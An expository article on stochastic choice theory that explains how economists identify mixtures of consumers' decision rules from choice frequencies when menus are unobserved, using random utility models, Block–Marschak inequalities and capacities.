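# Explaining choice frequencies by a distribution over decision rules when the analyst has no single probability model of the menus

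## What the analyst observes and what has to be explained

The theory of stochastic choice deals with choice frequencies, such as the share of commuters who take the bus or the share of patients who go to one hospital rather than another. Economists, psychologists and marketing researchers all use it. They usually explain a frequency by supposing that the population contains several kinds of chooser in certain proportions. For example, if 60% of sales go to one brand, perhaps 60% of buyers like that brand best.

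A purchase depends partly on what else the buyer could have bought, and the analyst often has no record of that. If 60% of buyers chose one brand, some of them may have wanted another that had sold out. If the analyst cannot say with what probability each kind of chooser faced each set of options, many populations of choosers fit the same sales figures. Econometricians call this partial identification, meaning that the data rule out some populations but leave more than one. The problem is then to describe exactly which populations remain.

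### Three rules and four menus

Suppose X is a set of three alternatives, a, b and c, such as three brands of the same product. A menu, A, is the set of alternatives from which a person actually chooses. It may be smaller than X because a brand was out of stock or because the shopper never noticed it. The menus in this example are the three pairs and X itself.

A decision rule, d, is a function that selects one alternative from each menu. The familiar kind maximizes a preference ordering, but Epstein and Patel (2026), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, place no restrictions on rules, so "take the cheapest" and "take the middle one" also qualify. Here there are three rules, each of which maximizes a preference ordering. Rule 1 ranks the alternatives a, b, c from best to worst, rule 2 ranks them b, c, a, and rule 3 ranks them c, a, b.

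| Menu | Rule 1 picks | Rule 2 picks | Rule 3 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | b | a |
| {a, c} | a | c | c |
| {b, c} | b | b | c |
| {a, b, c} | a | b | c |

Each rule has exactly one menu that lacks its favourite, and there it takes its second choice. No rule ever takes its last choice, because every menu holds something better. The example has no one-item menus because a person with a single option takes it whatever her tastes. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) assume nothing about menus except a minimum size, and they note that their model has no empirical content if that minimum is one.

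The analyst sees only the overall choice frequencies, λ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1): 60% of the population bought a, 30% bought b and 10% bought c. She wants a mixture, Q, which is a probability distribution over the decision rules. What connects the two is an accounting equation:

λ(a) = Σ_d Σ_A Q(d) π_d(A) 1[d(A) = a]

with the same equation for b and for c. It adds up every route by which someone could end up with a.

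The last factor, 1[d(A) = a], equals 1 if rule d picks a from menu A and 0 if it does not, and the analyst can read it off the table. The middle factor, π_d(A), is the probability that a person who uses rule d faces menu A. A shop may know what it had on the shelf, and a customer may know which items she looked at, but π_d also separates customers by their tastes, which no one records. The analyst wants to learn Q(d), the share of people who use rule d, but nobody observes it. Only λ, on the left, comes from the sales record.

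In the example the equation comes down to three lines:

0.6 = Q(1) [1 − π_1({b, c})] + Q(3) π_3({a, b})

0.3 = Q(2) [1 − π_2({a, c})] + Q(1) π_1({b, c})

0.1 = Q(3) [1 − π_3({a, b})] + Q(2) π_2({a, c})

The buyers of a are the rule 1 people who found their favourite, plus the rule 3 people who did not find theirs and bought a instead. The other two lines work the same way. Since frequencies sum to one, only two of the three lines are independent. They contain five free unknowns: two of the shares (which determine the third) and, for each of the three rules, the probability that its favourite is missing.

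A mixture rationalizes the data if it reproduces the observed frequencies under some menu distributions that the analyst allows. If everyone faces the full set, people get what they like best, so Q must equal λ and 60% of the population follow rule 1. If instead everybody finds brand a out of stock one time in three, while b and c are always available, the mixture Q = (0.9, 0, 0.1) fits just as well. Two thirds of the people who follow rule 1 buy a, which gives 0.6, and the other third buy b, which gives 0.3. The people who follow rule 3 buy c. Nobody in this case ranks b first, although b has 30% of sales.

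The identified set contains every mixture consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, and it is sharp if it contains no others. Epstein and Patel prove that, for a broad class of assumptions about menus, the identified set is a polytope, a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The analyst can therefore find the largest and smallest possible share of rule 1, for example, with a linear program, a standard computation that maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities.

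### What the records contain

The analyst could have told those two populations apart if she had recorded which menu each person faced. The best-studied kind of data consists of choice frequencies at each menu, ρ(a|A), the share choosing a among those who face menu A. If the shelf is always full, ρ(a|{a, b, c}) is 0.6. If a sells out a third of the time, it is 0.9, and there is a second menu, {b, c}, where 90% take b. Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, sets out the classic question about such data, which is whether one distribution of preference orderings can reproduce the frequencies at every menu at once, and random utility tests answer it. Such data are easy to produce in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides who sees which menu.

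Choice frequencies at each menu omit the share of people who faced that menu, which joint frequencies of menus and choices include. If μ(A) is the share of people who face menu A, the joint frequency of facing A and choosing a is μ(A)ρ(a|A). According to Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, many commercial scanner datasets log both the assortment on the shelf and the item sold, but researchers discard μ when they condition on the menu. Discarding it does no harm if menus reach people regardless of taste. Otherwise, a very high ρ(a|A) at a menu that few people saw may reflect only who saw it. Scanner logs also record what was on the shelf, and shoppers may not have considered all of it, so even these data may not contain menus in the sense that the accounting equation needs.

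The analyst may instead observe only the overall choice frequencies, the λ of the example. These are the joint frequencies summed over menus, λ(a) = Σ_A μ(A)ρ(a|A), so very different behavior can produce the same λ. In an example from *Marginal stochastic choice* (Azrieli and Rehbeck, 2025), the three pairs of alternatives from a, b and c occur equally often, and everyone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. Each alternative gets a third of the choices, and would still get a third if every choice were reversed.

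Poor records of this sort are common. Azrieli and Rehbeck quote the econometrician Charles Manski, who complained in 1977 that surveys often give the identities of the person and the chosen alternative "but not those of his feasible inferior alternatives". In examples from Barseghyan and colleagues, a researcher may know where a student enrolled but not which colleges admitted her, or which hospital a patient went to but not which ones the referring doctor offered.

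Some datasets fall in between. Azrieli and Rehbeck study an analyst who has λ and μ separately, for example when a statistical agency measures how often products are out of stock and the sales figures come from another source. She then knows how often each menu occurs but not what people chose from it.

### Shares of a population, or one person's changing tastes

So far Q has meant population shares. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, illustrate this interpretation with two shops. An analyst knows how many people bought Italian wine in one shop and how many bought French cheese in the other, but not whether they were the same people. Each person has stable preferences, so the frequencies come from differences between people.

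The same equation can describe a single person whose preferences vary from one occasion to the next. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory of this kind in 1995. In Braga's summary, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, each individual has a set of preference orderings and a probability distribution over them, and makes each decision with an ordering drawn at random. Q(2) is then the probability that she ranks b first on a given occasion, λ(b) is the share of her purchases that go to b, and π_2 describes the menus she tends to face when she ranks b first.

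If each person buys only once, the analyst cannot use λ to distinguish between the two readings, but repeated purchases could help. Suppose everyone chooses from the full set twice and Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). People with stable tastes buy the same brand both times, while a person who draws a new ordering each time buys the same brand twice with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

Epstein and Patel use the population reading. They note that the same method could be used to infer the distribution of menus, but they try to infer Q instead because of a common presumption that preferences, unlike menus, carry over from one choice problem to the next. If so, an analyst who has learned something about Q can draw some conclusions about choices in a new setting. The presumption seems to need more defence for one person's shifting tastes, since whatever shifts them may also change with the setting.

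### What it means to have no common probability model of the menus

In the simplest situation, everybody faces the same menu distribution, so π_d = π for every rule d, but the analyst does not know π. Stock-outs are the natural example. Azrieli and Rehbeck cite an estimate that about 8% of grocery items are out of stock at any time, and they add that inventory records do not establish what a shopper could buy, because items in the storeroom sometimes never reach the shelf. Conlon and Mortimer (2008), in *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, used a wireless system that recorded what was available in 54 vending machines every four hours. When they took availability into account, their demand estimates changed significantly, and the corrected model predicted a significantly larger effect of stock-outs on profits. Even here, the assumption of a common π is slightly doubtful,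 because a snack runs out soonest where most people like it. In data pooled over many machines, people who like the snack may therefore find it out of stock more often than other customers do.

In other settings the menu distribution differs between rules. Buyers do not consider everything for sale, and what they consider is related to what they like. Barseghyan and colleagues mention shoppers who know of only some of the computers on the market, and households that may never have looked beyond their current electricity supplier. Sellers strengthen this relationship. Wang's examples include a food-delivery service that shows people restaurants similar to those they have ordered from before, and an insurance broker who presents the plans a household will probably like. In its model of insurance-type decisions, *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) lets the distribution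 of considered options depend on a person's preference type.

Letting the menu distribution π_d vary with the rule d can keep more mixtures in the identified set. In the three-brand example, suppose Q = (0, 0.4, 0.6), so no one ranks a first. Suppose also that the rule 3 people never find c and all settle for a, while the rule 2 people miss b a quarter of the time and take c. Sales are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, exactly as observed. Requiring a common menu distribution would exclude this mixture, because that distribution would have to give {a, b} probability 1 to account for the sales of a and {a, c} probability 1/4 to account for the sales of c.

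The analyst may also have an estimate of the menu distribution, from a store audit for instance, but not trust it enough to rely on it alone. Epstein and Patel propose replacing the single distribution π_d with a set of distributions, Π_d. She chooses this set rather than observing it, and makes it larger if she wants her conclusions to hold under more doubt about the menu distribution. If each Π_d contains one distribution, she is back to a fully specified model. If each contains every distribution over the menus, she assumes nothing about how menus arise, and the identified set is large. The useful cases lie between these two, and convex capacities, which generalize probability measures, describe many of them.

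Epstein and Patel consider two analysts who are uncertain about menus in different ways. One is certain that every decision rule faces the same menu distribution but doesn't know which distribution it is. The other thinks the distributions are approximately the same and wants to guard against small differences in any direction. Their definition of rationalizing fits only the second analyst, because it lets any π_d in Π_d occur together with any distribution in the set for another rule. Requiring identical distributions is an extra restriction, which can only remove mixtures from the identified set. This restriction may be justified when menus vary because of stock-outs. But Epstein and Patel argue that if menus are whatever people happened to consider, we should expect them to depend on the decision rule, which makes the restriction hard to defend.

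## The standard approach: one distribution of preferences for every menu

The theory of stochastic choice usually starts with an analyst who has better records than the one in the three-brand example. She knows the choice frequencies at each menu, ρ(a|A), and assumes that every decision rule maximizes a preference ordering. In *Revealed stochastic preference*, McFadden (2005) considers whether one distribution of orderings fits every menu. He treats this as the population version of a classical check on whether a single preference explains one consumer's purchases.

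According to the random utility model, there is a mixture Q over preference orderings such that, for every menu A and every alternative a in A,

ρ(a|A) = Σ_d Q(d) 1[d(A) = a]

ρ(a|A) is the Q-probability of the orderings that rank a first among the members of A. The name comes from an equivalent description, in which each person has randomly drawn utilities for the alternatives and chooses the available option with the highest utility. Three alternatives have six possible orderings, including the three rules in the earlier example. The notation abc stands for the ordering that ranks a best, b second and c worst, so rules 1, 2 and 3 are abc, bca and cab.

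### Why a single Q is an assumption

The formula has no menu distribution in it, although the accounting equation for λ did. To see where it went, take only the people who face menu A. By Bayes' rule, the share of them who use rule d is Q(d)π_d(A)/μ(A), where μ(A) is the share of the whole population that faces A. The frequency at A is therefore

ρ(a|A) = Σ_d [Q(d) π_d(A)/μ(A)] 1[d(A) = a]

If the menu distribution is the same for every rule, π_d(A) equals μ(A) for every d and the two cancel, leaving the random utility formula. Otherwise, the weights in square brackets change from menu to menu. Using the same Q for every menu therefore means assuming that people who face different menus have the same distribution of preferences.

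An experimenter can make the distribution of preferences the same for every menu by assigning menus at random. Without random assignment, the analyst needs an argument for assuming a single distribution. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, use the example of commuters who can walk, drive, or take a bus or train, but some options are unavailable from some homes. They note in a footnote that a single distribution makes sense if the analyst believes preferences are independent of where people live. But somebody who likes trains may well rent a flat near a station. People who like trains would then be overrepresented among those whose menus include the train, which is the kind of dependence that Wang studies.

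### Three alternatives: regularity is the whole test

If the distribution of preferences is the same for every menu, the share of a cannot fall when other options are removed, because any ordering that ranks a first in the larger menu also ranks it first in the smaller one. Formally, ρ(a|A) ≥ ρ(a|B) whenever A is a subset of B that contains a. Economists call this property regularity.

The size of the increase also carries information. When c disappears from {a, b, c}, the new buyers of a are people who would have bought c and who prefer a to b. Only the ordering cab fits that description, so

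Q(cab) = ρ(a|{a, b}) − ρ(a|{a, b, c})

The same reasoning works for the other five orderings. Suppose the analyst of the three brands has choice frequencies for every menu. When all three brands are available, 60% choose a, 30% choose b and 10% choose c. When only two are available, 70% choose a over b, 90% choose b over c, and 60% choose a over c.

| Ordering | Its share under the random utility model | Value |
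|---|---|---|
| abc | ρ(b\|{b, c}) − ρ(b\|X) | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| acb | ρ(c\|{b, c}) − ρ(c\|X) | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| bac | ρ(a\|{a, c}) − ρ(a\|X) | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| bca | ρ(c\|{a, c}) − ρ(c\|X) | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
| cab | ρ(a\|{a, b}) − ρ(a\|X) | 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 |
| cba | ρ(b\|{a, b}) − ρ(b\|X) | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |

So 60% of people follow rule 1, 30% follow rule 2 and 10% follow rule 3. The overall frequencies alone were also consistent with a population in which 90% followed rule 1 and brand a was often out of stock. But in that population, brand a would have had 90% of sales whenever all three brands were on the shelf, and the new records show that it did not.

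The six differences always add up to one, and if none is negative they form a mixture that reproduces the data at every menu. Requiring them to be non-negative gives the Block–Marschak inequalities for three alternatives, which H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak introduced around 1960. Strictly, their list has two further kinds of inequality. One kind is ρ(a|X) ≥ 0, which holds for any frequency. The other is

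1 − ρ(a|{a, b}) − ρ(a|{a, c}) + ρ(a|X) ≥ 0

The left side is the share of people who rank a last. It equals the sum of the table's entries for bca and cba, so it is nonnegative whenever both entries are. For three alternatives, the random utility model therefore holds exactly when regularity does, and the data determine the mixture completely.

### Falmagne's theorem

Both of these conclusions fail with four alternatives. Suppose a and b each get half the choices when they are the only options, and a still gets half when either c or d is added, but only a quarter when both are. Regularity allows this because a's share never rises as the menu grows, but the random utility model rules it out. Under that model, half of the people prefer a to b. Since a keeps its half when c is added, all of those people must also prefer a to c and, by the same argument, to d. Half the population should therefore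 choose a from the full set.

The general Block–Marschak inequalities detect problems of this kind. For each menu A and each a in A, define

q(a, A) = Σ_{B ⊇ A} (−1)^{|B∖A|} ρ(a|B)

The sum starts with the frequency of a at A, subtracts its frequency at each menu with one more member, adds back its frequency at each menu with two more, and so on. If the model holds, q(a, A) is the share of people who rank everything outside A above a, and a above everything else in A. In the four-alternative example,

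q(a, {a, b}) = ρ(a|{a, b}) − ρ(a|{a, b, c}) − ρ(a|{a, b, d}) + ρ(a|{a, b, c, d}) = 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25

This ought to be the share of people who rank c and d above a, and a above b, and no share can be negative.

The inequalities are necessary because each q(a, A) has to be a probability. They are also sufficient, though this is harder to prove. If the analyst observes every menu and every q(a, A) is non-negative, some mixture of orderings generates the data. The mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved sufficiency in 1978. *A short proof of a theorem of Falmagne* (Fiorini, 2004) gives a more intuitive argument, which treats the q(a, A) as flows through a network.

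A person can remove her favourite alternative from the full set X, then her favourite among those that remain, until nothing is left. The menus she passes through form a path from X to the empty set, and each ordering corresponds to exactly one such path. For each menu A and each alternative a in A, an arrow with weight q(a, A) runs from A to the menu that remains when a is removed. Because the choice frequencies at every menu sum to one, the weight flowing into any intermediate menu equals the weight flowing out, and the total weight leaving X is one.

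If no weight is negative, the analyst can build a mixture as follows. She follows arrows with positive weight from X all the way down. Such a path always exists because whatever flows into a menu also flows out. She finds the smallest weight on the path, assigns that much probability to the corresponding ordering, and subtracts it from every arrow on the path. At least one arrow now has zero weight, and the remaining weights still form a balanced flow. She repeats this until no weight remains. The assigned probabilities add up to one and reproduce every frequency.

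Falmagne's theorem also greatly reduces the work. Ten alternatives have 3,628,800 orderings, but the network has only 5,120 arrows. For fifteen alternatives, *An Alternative Approach for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Turansick, 2025) compares roughly 1.3 trillion orderings with 245,760 arrows.

### An axiom for incomplete menu data

To calculate q(a, A), the analyst needs choice frequencies at every menu that contains A. Few datasets outside the laboratory include them all. If she observes only pairs, for example, the Block–Marschak inequalities have no empirical content.

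Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition that works for any collection of menus. Write down a finite list of choices, (a_1, A_1), ..., (a_n, A_n), where each a_j belongs to the observed menu A_j. The list may contain the same choice several times. The McFadden–Richter axiom requires that, for every such list,

Σ_j ρ(a_j|A_j) ≤ max_d Σ_j 1[d(A_j) = a_j]

The right side is the largest number of choices on the list that are consistent with a single ordering. Border gives a short proof that the random utility model implies the axiom. Each person in the population would make some number of the listed choices, and the left side is the average of these numbers, so it cannot exceed the maximum on the right side.

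Suppose the analyst observes choices only from the three pairs in {a, b, c}, and 90% of people choose a over b, 90% choose b over c, and 90% choose c over a. If the list consists of these three choices, their frequencies sum to 2.7. Any ordering is consistent with at most two of the three choices, since anyone who ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c. Under any mixture of orderings, the frequencies therefore sum to at most 2, so the data violate the axiom.

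Border shows that if each of the three choices has frequency α, a mixture of orderings can produce them only if 3α ≤ 2, so the frequencies would have to fall to 2/3 or below. The reversed list (b over a, c over b, a over c) gives 3(1 − α) ≤ 2, so α must also be at least 1/3. For any α in this range, he gives a mixture that works, with probability α − 1/3 on each of abc, bca and cab, and 2/3 − α on each of the other three orderings. At the upper limit of 2/3, the population consists of rules 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers.

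When frequencies of 0.9 fail the test, one possible explanation is that some people do not maximize an ordering. If the analyst allows every function from menus to alternatives as a decision rule, as Epstein and Patel do, then a single Q can explain any frequencies, because she can suppose that each person's choice at one menu is statistically independent of that person's choice at any other. Frequencies can fail the test only if she restricts the rules to orderings or to some other limited class.

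The other possibility is that everyone does maximize an ordering, but the distribution of orderings differs between menus. Suppose rules 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and each person faces the pair made up of her best and worst alternatives 10% of the time and each of the other two pairs 45% of the time. Rule 2 ranks b first and a last, so its users make up 10% of the people who face {a, b}. Only they pick b from that pair, so a gets 90%. The same calculation gives 90% for b over c and for c over a. People with stable, transitive preferences can therefore produce data that no single distribution of orderings can explain. A rejection counts against the combination of two assumptions, that everyone maximizes an ordering and that the distribution of orderings is the same at every menu, and the analyst cannot tell from the frequencies alone which one to give up.

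### Stoye's proof

The remaining step is to show that the axiom is sufficient as well as necessary. Earlier published proofs took several pages or relied on a chain of intermediate results. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, proves sufficiency in one paragraph by treating the data as a point in space and using a mostly geometric argument.

The first step is to write all the observed frequencies as one vector, with an entry for each alternative in each observed menu. The example with three pairs has six entries. Listed as a over b, b over a, b over c, c over b, c over a, a over c, they are (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). Each ordering also has such a vector, made up of ones and zeros because the ordering determines the choice from every menu. For abc it is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

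A mixture of orderings generates a weighted average of these deterministic patterns, with Q as the weights. The data are therefore rationalizable if and only if they lie in the convex hull of the patterns, the set of all their weighted averages. The hull is a polytope whose corners are the patterns.

If a point lies outside a polytope, a flat surface (a hyperplane) separates it from the polytope. Some vector of weights, T, therefore makes the weighted sum of the data entries strictly larger than the weighted sum for any pattern. This inequality violates the axiom if the weights are nonnegative whole numbers. The axiom requires such weights because they count how often each choice appears on a list.

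Stoye closes this gap in two steps. First, the entries of the data vector add up to the number of observed menus, and so do the entries of each pattern, so adding the same constant to every weight raises both sides of the comparison equally. A large enough constant makes all the weights positive. Second, because the inequality is strict, it still holds after the analyst rounds each weight to a close enough fraction. Multiplying by a common denominator then turns the fractions into whole numbers. Each whole number is how many times a choice appears in a list, and the frequencies of the choices in that list, counting repetitions, sum to more than any ordering can achieve. In the example, the weights (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) suffice and give the list whose sum was 2.7.

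The argument does not require the patterns to come from preference orderings. Stoye points out that one could define the admissible deterministic behavior more narrowly or more loosely. An analyst interested in another class of decision rules would start with a different set of corners.

Applying the axiom requires checking only finitely many of the infinitely many possible lists, because a polytope has finitely many faces and one list for each face is enough. But finding the faces from the corners generally takes too much computation to be practical. When the menus are all the pairs from at most five alternatives, the faces correspond to triangle inequalities such as the one the 0.9 example violates. For pairs from larger sets, Kono and colleagues described finding a complete list of inequalities without redundancies as an open question since the 1980s.

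The analyst can avoid using the faces. Border sets up a linear program with the probabilities Q(d) as unknowns and looks for non-negative values that reproduce the frequencies. If there are none, the solution of the dual program (a companion problem that every linear program has) gives the weights of an inequality that the frequencies violate. But the program has one unknown for each ordering, and the number of orderings grows very quickly. Statistical tests of the model have the same problem.

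### Newer conditions for limited data

Turansick avoids this by using Falmagne's theorem. If a mixture explains the frequencies at the observed menus, it also implies frequencies at the unobserved ones, and the completed data satisfy all the Block–Marschak inequalities. If the analyst can fill in the missing frequencies so that all the inequalities hold, Falmagne's theorem guarantees that some mixture explains the completed data. She can therefore treat the unknown flows q(a, A) as the variables of a linear program and ignore the orderings.

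In the example with the three pairs, the missing menu is {a, b, c}. By regularity, a's share there cannot exceed 0.1, because only 10% choose a over c. The same limit applies to b, which only 10% choose over a, and to c, which only 10% choose over b. The three shares must sum to one, but under these limits they sum to at most 0.3. If the frequency is α instead of 0.9, the same calculation requires the smaller of α and 1 − α to be at least a third, which is Border's condition again.

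Turansick also derives a new axiom for data with missing menus from this linear program. The axiom refers only to menus, choices and the probability that has to pass through them. The McFadden–Richter axiom, by contrast, cannot be stated without referring to the model under test, because its right side is a maximum over orderings.

Kono and colleagues deal with a different gap in the data, where the analyst never observes how often people choose certain alternatives. An analyst may be able to tell from company revenues how many commuters take the bus or the train, but not how many walk or drive. Empirical researchers often merge the unobserved alternatives into a single "outside option". Kono and colleagues instead derive a finite set of inequalities, none of them redundant, that are necessary and sufficient for the observed frequencies to be consistent with the random utility model.

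Some of these are the ordinary Block–Marschak inequalities for the observed alternatives. The new ones compare sums of Block–Marschak terms, and the commuters give a simple case. Anyone who ranks the bus above the train, and the train above at least one of walking and driving, must also rank the bus above at least one of walking and driving. Writing b and t for bus and train, w and d for walking and driving, and X for all four, this means that

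q(t, {t, w}) + q(t, {t, d}) + q(t, {t, w, d}) ≤ q(b, {b, t, w}) + q(b, {b, t, d}) + q(b, X)

The left side is the share of people who rank the bus above the train and the train above at least one of walking and driving. The right side is the share who rank the bus above the train and above at least one of the other two. An analyst who has the bus and train frequencies for every menu can calculate both sides without knowing how many people walk and how many drive. She would miss this restriction if she merged walking and driving into one category.

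The same network is also useful for prediction. A government planning a petrol tax would like to know how many people drive. Kono and colleagues use linear programming to find the smallest and largest shares of drivers consistent with the random utility model and the observed frequencies. With a merged outside option, the analyst would learn only that the share of drivers is between zero and the share of people who do not use public transport.

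### Different mixtures with identical choices

If the choice frequencies pass all these tests, some mixture of orderings fits them. With four or more alternatives, many mixtures may fit, even when the analyst observes every menu without error. In the standard example, from the mathematician Peter Fishburn, two different populations produce the same choice frequencies on every menu. In the first, half the people rank the alternatives abcd and half rank them badc. In the second, half rank them abdc and half rank them bacd.

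The two populations produce the same choice frequencies on every menu. If a menu contains both a and b, each gets half the choices in both populations, because everyone ranks these two above c and d. If it contains only one of them, everyone chooses it. The only other menu with more than one option is {c, d}, where each option again gets half the choices in both populations. But the two populations have no ordering in common, so the analyst cannot tell which orderings people have.

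The two populations differ in how the halves of each ordering are paired. In the first, the people who prefer a to b are the ones who prefer c to d, while in the second they prefer d to c. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) relates this to the fact that two marginal distributions do not determine the joint distribution. Choice frequencies show how many people prefer a to b and how many prefer c to d, but not how many have both preferences.

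In the network, the flow divides as it leaves X, with half removing a first and half removing b first. The two streams meet at {c, d} and then divide again. The weights on the arrows do not specify which incoming stream continues along which outgoing arrow, and each way of connecting them gives a different mixture. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, shows that uniqueness can fail only in this way. A mixture is the only one consistent with its choice frequencies unless it gives positive probability to two orderings that have the same set of alternatives in the top few places but order both that set and the remaining alternatives differently.

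This cannot happen with three alternatives, because one of the two groups would have only one member. With four or more alternatives, any mixture that gives positive probability to every ordering contains such pairs, so some other mixture fits the same data.

Caradonna and Turansick prove that two mixtures generate the same choice frequencies at every menu if and only if a finite sequence of swaps leads from one to the other. Each swap exchanges the bottom segments of two orderings that have the same top group, and moves equal amounts of probability from the old pair to the new one. This leaves every choice frequency unchanged. A single swap may not be enough, and they give an example with six alternatives that requires two.

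In Fishburn's example, the swaps produce a line segment of distributions. The analyst can move any fraction of the first population's probability to the second, so the share of abcd can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and this share determines the other three. The standard model's identified set is therefore already a polytope, even though the analyst knows every menu and has assumed that menus are unrelated to preferences. Theorists have restored uniqueness by admitting only certain preferences, such as expected utility preferences over lotteries. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) reviews and extends this literature.

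Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict. If she wants to predict how the whole population would choose from some menu in X, all the mixtures give the same prediction. But suppose a shop plans to offer c and d only to customers who chose a over b. In the first population all of them would take c, and in the second all of them would take d.

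## Stating what is known about menus as a set of probabilities

The random utility model needs no menu distribution, but an analyst who has only the overall frequencies λ must get information about menus from another source. Suppose in the three-brand example an auditor checked the shelf every morning and found four menus equally often: M1 = {a, b}, M2 = {a, c}, M3 = {b, c} and M4 = {a, b, c}. Let 𝒜 be the collection of these menus.

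The simplest approach is to trust the audit and set π_d = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for every rule. The accounting equation then has a single solution, in which about 77% of people follow rule 1, 14% follow rule 2 and 9% follow rule 3. The shares are this precise only because the audit fixes π_d. If shoppers overlook brands that the auditor noticed, or if the shelf empties in the afternoon, the shares are wrong and the analyst cannot detect the error from λ.

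For each rule d, the analyst can write down a set Π_d of distributions instead of a single one. The sets may differ between rules. For example, people who follow rule 1 like brand a best, and if they tend to visit a second shop when it is missing, M3 is rarer for them than in the audit. The analyst could then centre Π_1 on (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3) and leave the other two sets centred on the audit. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019), in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*, describe two ways to read such a set. Either one of its members is the true distribution and the analyst does not know which, or the members are the opinions of different experts.

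### Lower bounds in place of probabilities

A set of distributions is easier to handle if the analyst can summarize it by lower bounds. For each collection of menus, she records the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. She needs bounds for collections as well as single menus because a rule usually picks the same alternative from several menus. Rule 1 picks *a* from M1, M2 and M4, so the probability of that collection is the share of people using rule 1 who buy *a*.

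Bounds of this kind form a capacity, a function ν that assigns each collection a number between 0 and 1, with ν(∅) = 0 and ν(𝒜) = 1, and never assigns a collection less than any of its subcollections. Unlike a probability, a capacity need not be additive. Suppose a shop recorded that all three brands were on the shelf for 60% of visits and that exactly one was missing for the other 40%, but not which one. Then ν({M4}) = 0.6 and ν({M1, M2, M3}) = 0.4, but ν({M1}), ν({M2}) and ν({M3}) are all 0, because any one of these three menus may never have been offered.

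The core of a capacity ν is the set of all probability measures π that satisfy π(C) ≥ ν(C) for every collection C. For the shop's log, the core consists of the distributions consistent with the log, which are those that give M4 probability 0.6 and divide the other 0.4 among the three pairs in any way.

A capacity is convex if, for any two collections C and D,

ν(C ∪ D) + ν(C ∩ D) ≥ ν(C) + ν(D)

Equivalently, adding a menu to a larger collection raises the bound by at least as much as adding it to a smaller one. In the shop's log, adding M3 to the empty collection raises the bound by 0, and adding it to {M1, M2} raises it by 0.4.

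Not every capacity is convex. For example, with four menus, ν could be 0 for single menus and 0.5 for every collection of two or three. The convexity inequality then fails for C = {M1, M2} and D = {M1, M3}, because the left side is 0.5 + 0 and the right side is 1. The bound of 0.5 for three menus is also too low. Any two menus must have a probability of at least 0.5, and so must the other two, so every pair has exactly 0.5. The core therefore contains only the uniform distribution, which gives three menus 0.75. This cannot happen with a convex capacity, because some distribution in the core attains each bound.

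Belief functions are a special kind of convex capacity. A belief function comes from a randomly drawn set, and ν(C) is the probability that the drawn set lies inside C. The shop's log is an example. An entry drawn at random narrows the menu down to {M4} with probability 0.6 and to {M1, M2, M3} with probability 0.4. To test whether a given capacity is a belief function, one can try to recover the probabilities of the drawn sets. Miranda, Pelessoni and Vicig (2023), in *Vertical Barrier Models as Unified Distortions*, give the formula

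m(C) = Σ_{B ⊆ C} (−1)^{|C∖B|} ν(B)

The capacity is a belief function exactly when no m(C) is negative. The alternating sum has the same form as the Block–Marschak terms, and in both cases a negative value means that the term cannot be a probability.

### From complete ignorance to bounds around an estimate

Epstein and Patel list five specifications of Π_d from Wasserman and Kadane's *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* (1990). That paper uses sets of this kind to bound the conclusions of a statistician who is unsure of her prior probabilities.

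Under **complete ignorance**, the analyst is certain only that the menu is one of the four in 𝒜. Π_d then contains every distribution over 𝒜, and the capacity ν_d(C) is 0 for every collection C except 𝒜 itself. Barseghyan and colleagues study this case.

Under complete ignorance, almost any data are consistent with some mixture of rules. Epstein and Patel prove this by assigning each alternative that people bought to one rule that would choose it from some menu. They give each rule a share equal to the total sales of its alternatives, then choose menus for each rule that produce those sales. For example, assigning a and b to rule 1 and c to rule 3 gives Q = (0.9, 0, 0.1), the population in which one third of the rule 1 people cannot find brand a.

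Even here, the choice of 𝒜 is an assumption that affects which mixtures fit the data. In another example from Epstein and Patel, half the population buys a, a quarter buys b and a quarter buys c. The possible menus are {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and a quarter of the population has each of the orderings abc, bac, bca and cba. This mixture fits if half of those who rank b first face {a} alone. If the analyst rules out that menu, everyone who ranks b first buys b, so b would have at least half of the sales and the mixture no longer fits.

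**ε-contamination.** The analyst starts from a focal distribution, π̂_d, such as the audit, and gives it the weight 1 − ε. The remaining weight goes to a distribution about which she assumes nothing:

Π_d = {(1 − ε)π̂_d + επ̃ : π̃ is any distribution over 𝒜}

The capacity is ν_d(C) = (1 − ε)π̂_d(C) for every C other than 𝒜. The analyst trusts the focal distribution completely when ε = 0 and is completely ignorant about the menus when ε = 1. Setting ε = 0.2 is like assuming that the audit is right for 80% of the people who use the rule and that the other 20% could face any menus.

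**A neighbourhood of the focal distribution.** Here she believes that the true distribution is close to a focal distribution P_d. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any collection of menus, and Π_d contains every distribution within a distance δ, including those at exactly δ. For C other than 𝒜, the capacity is

ν_d(C) = max{P_d(C) − δ, 0}

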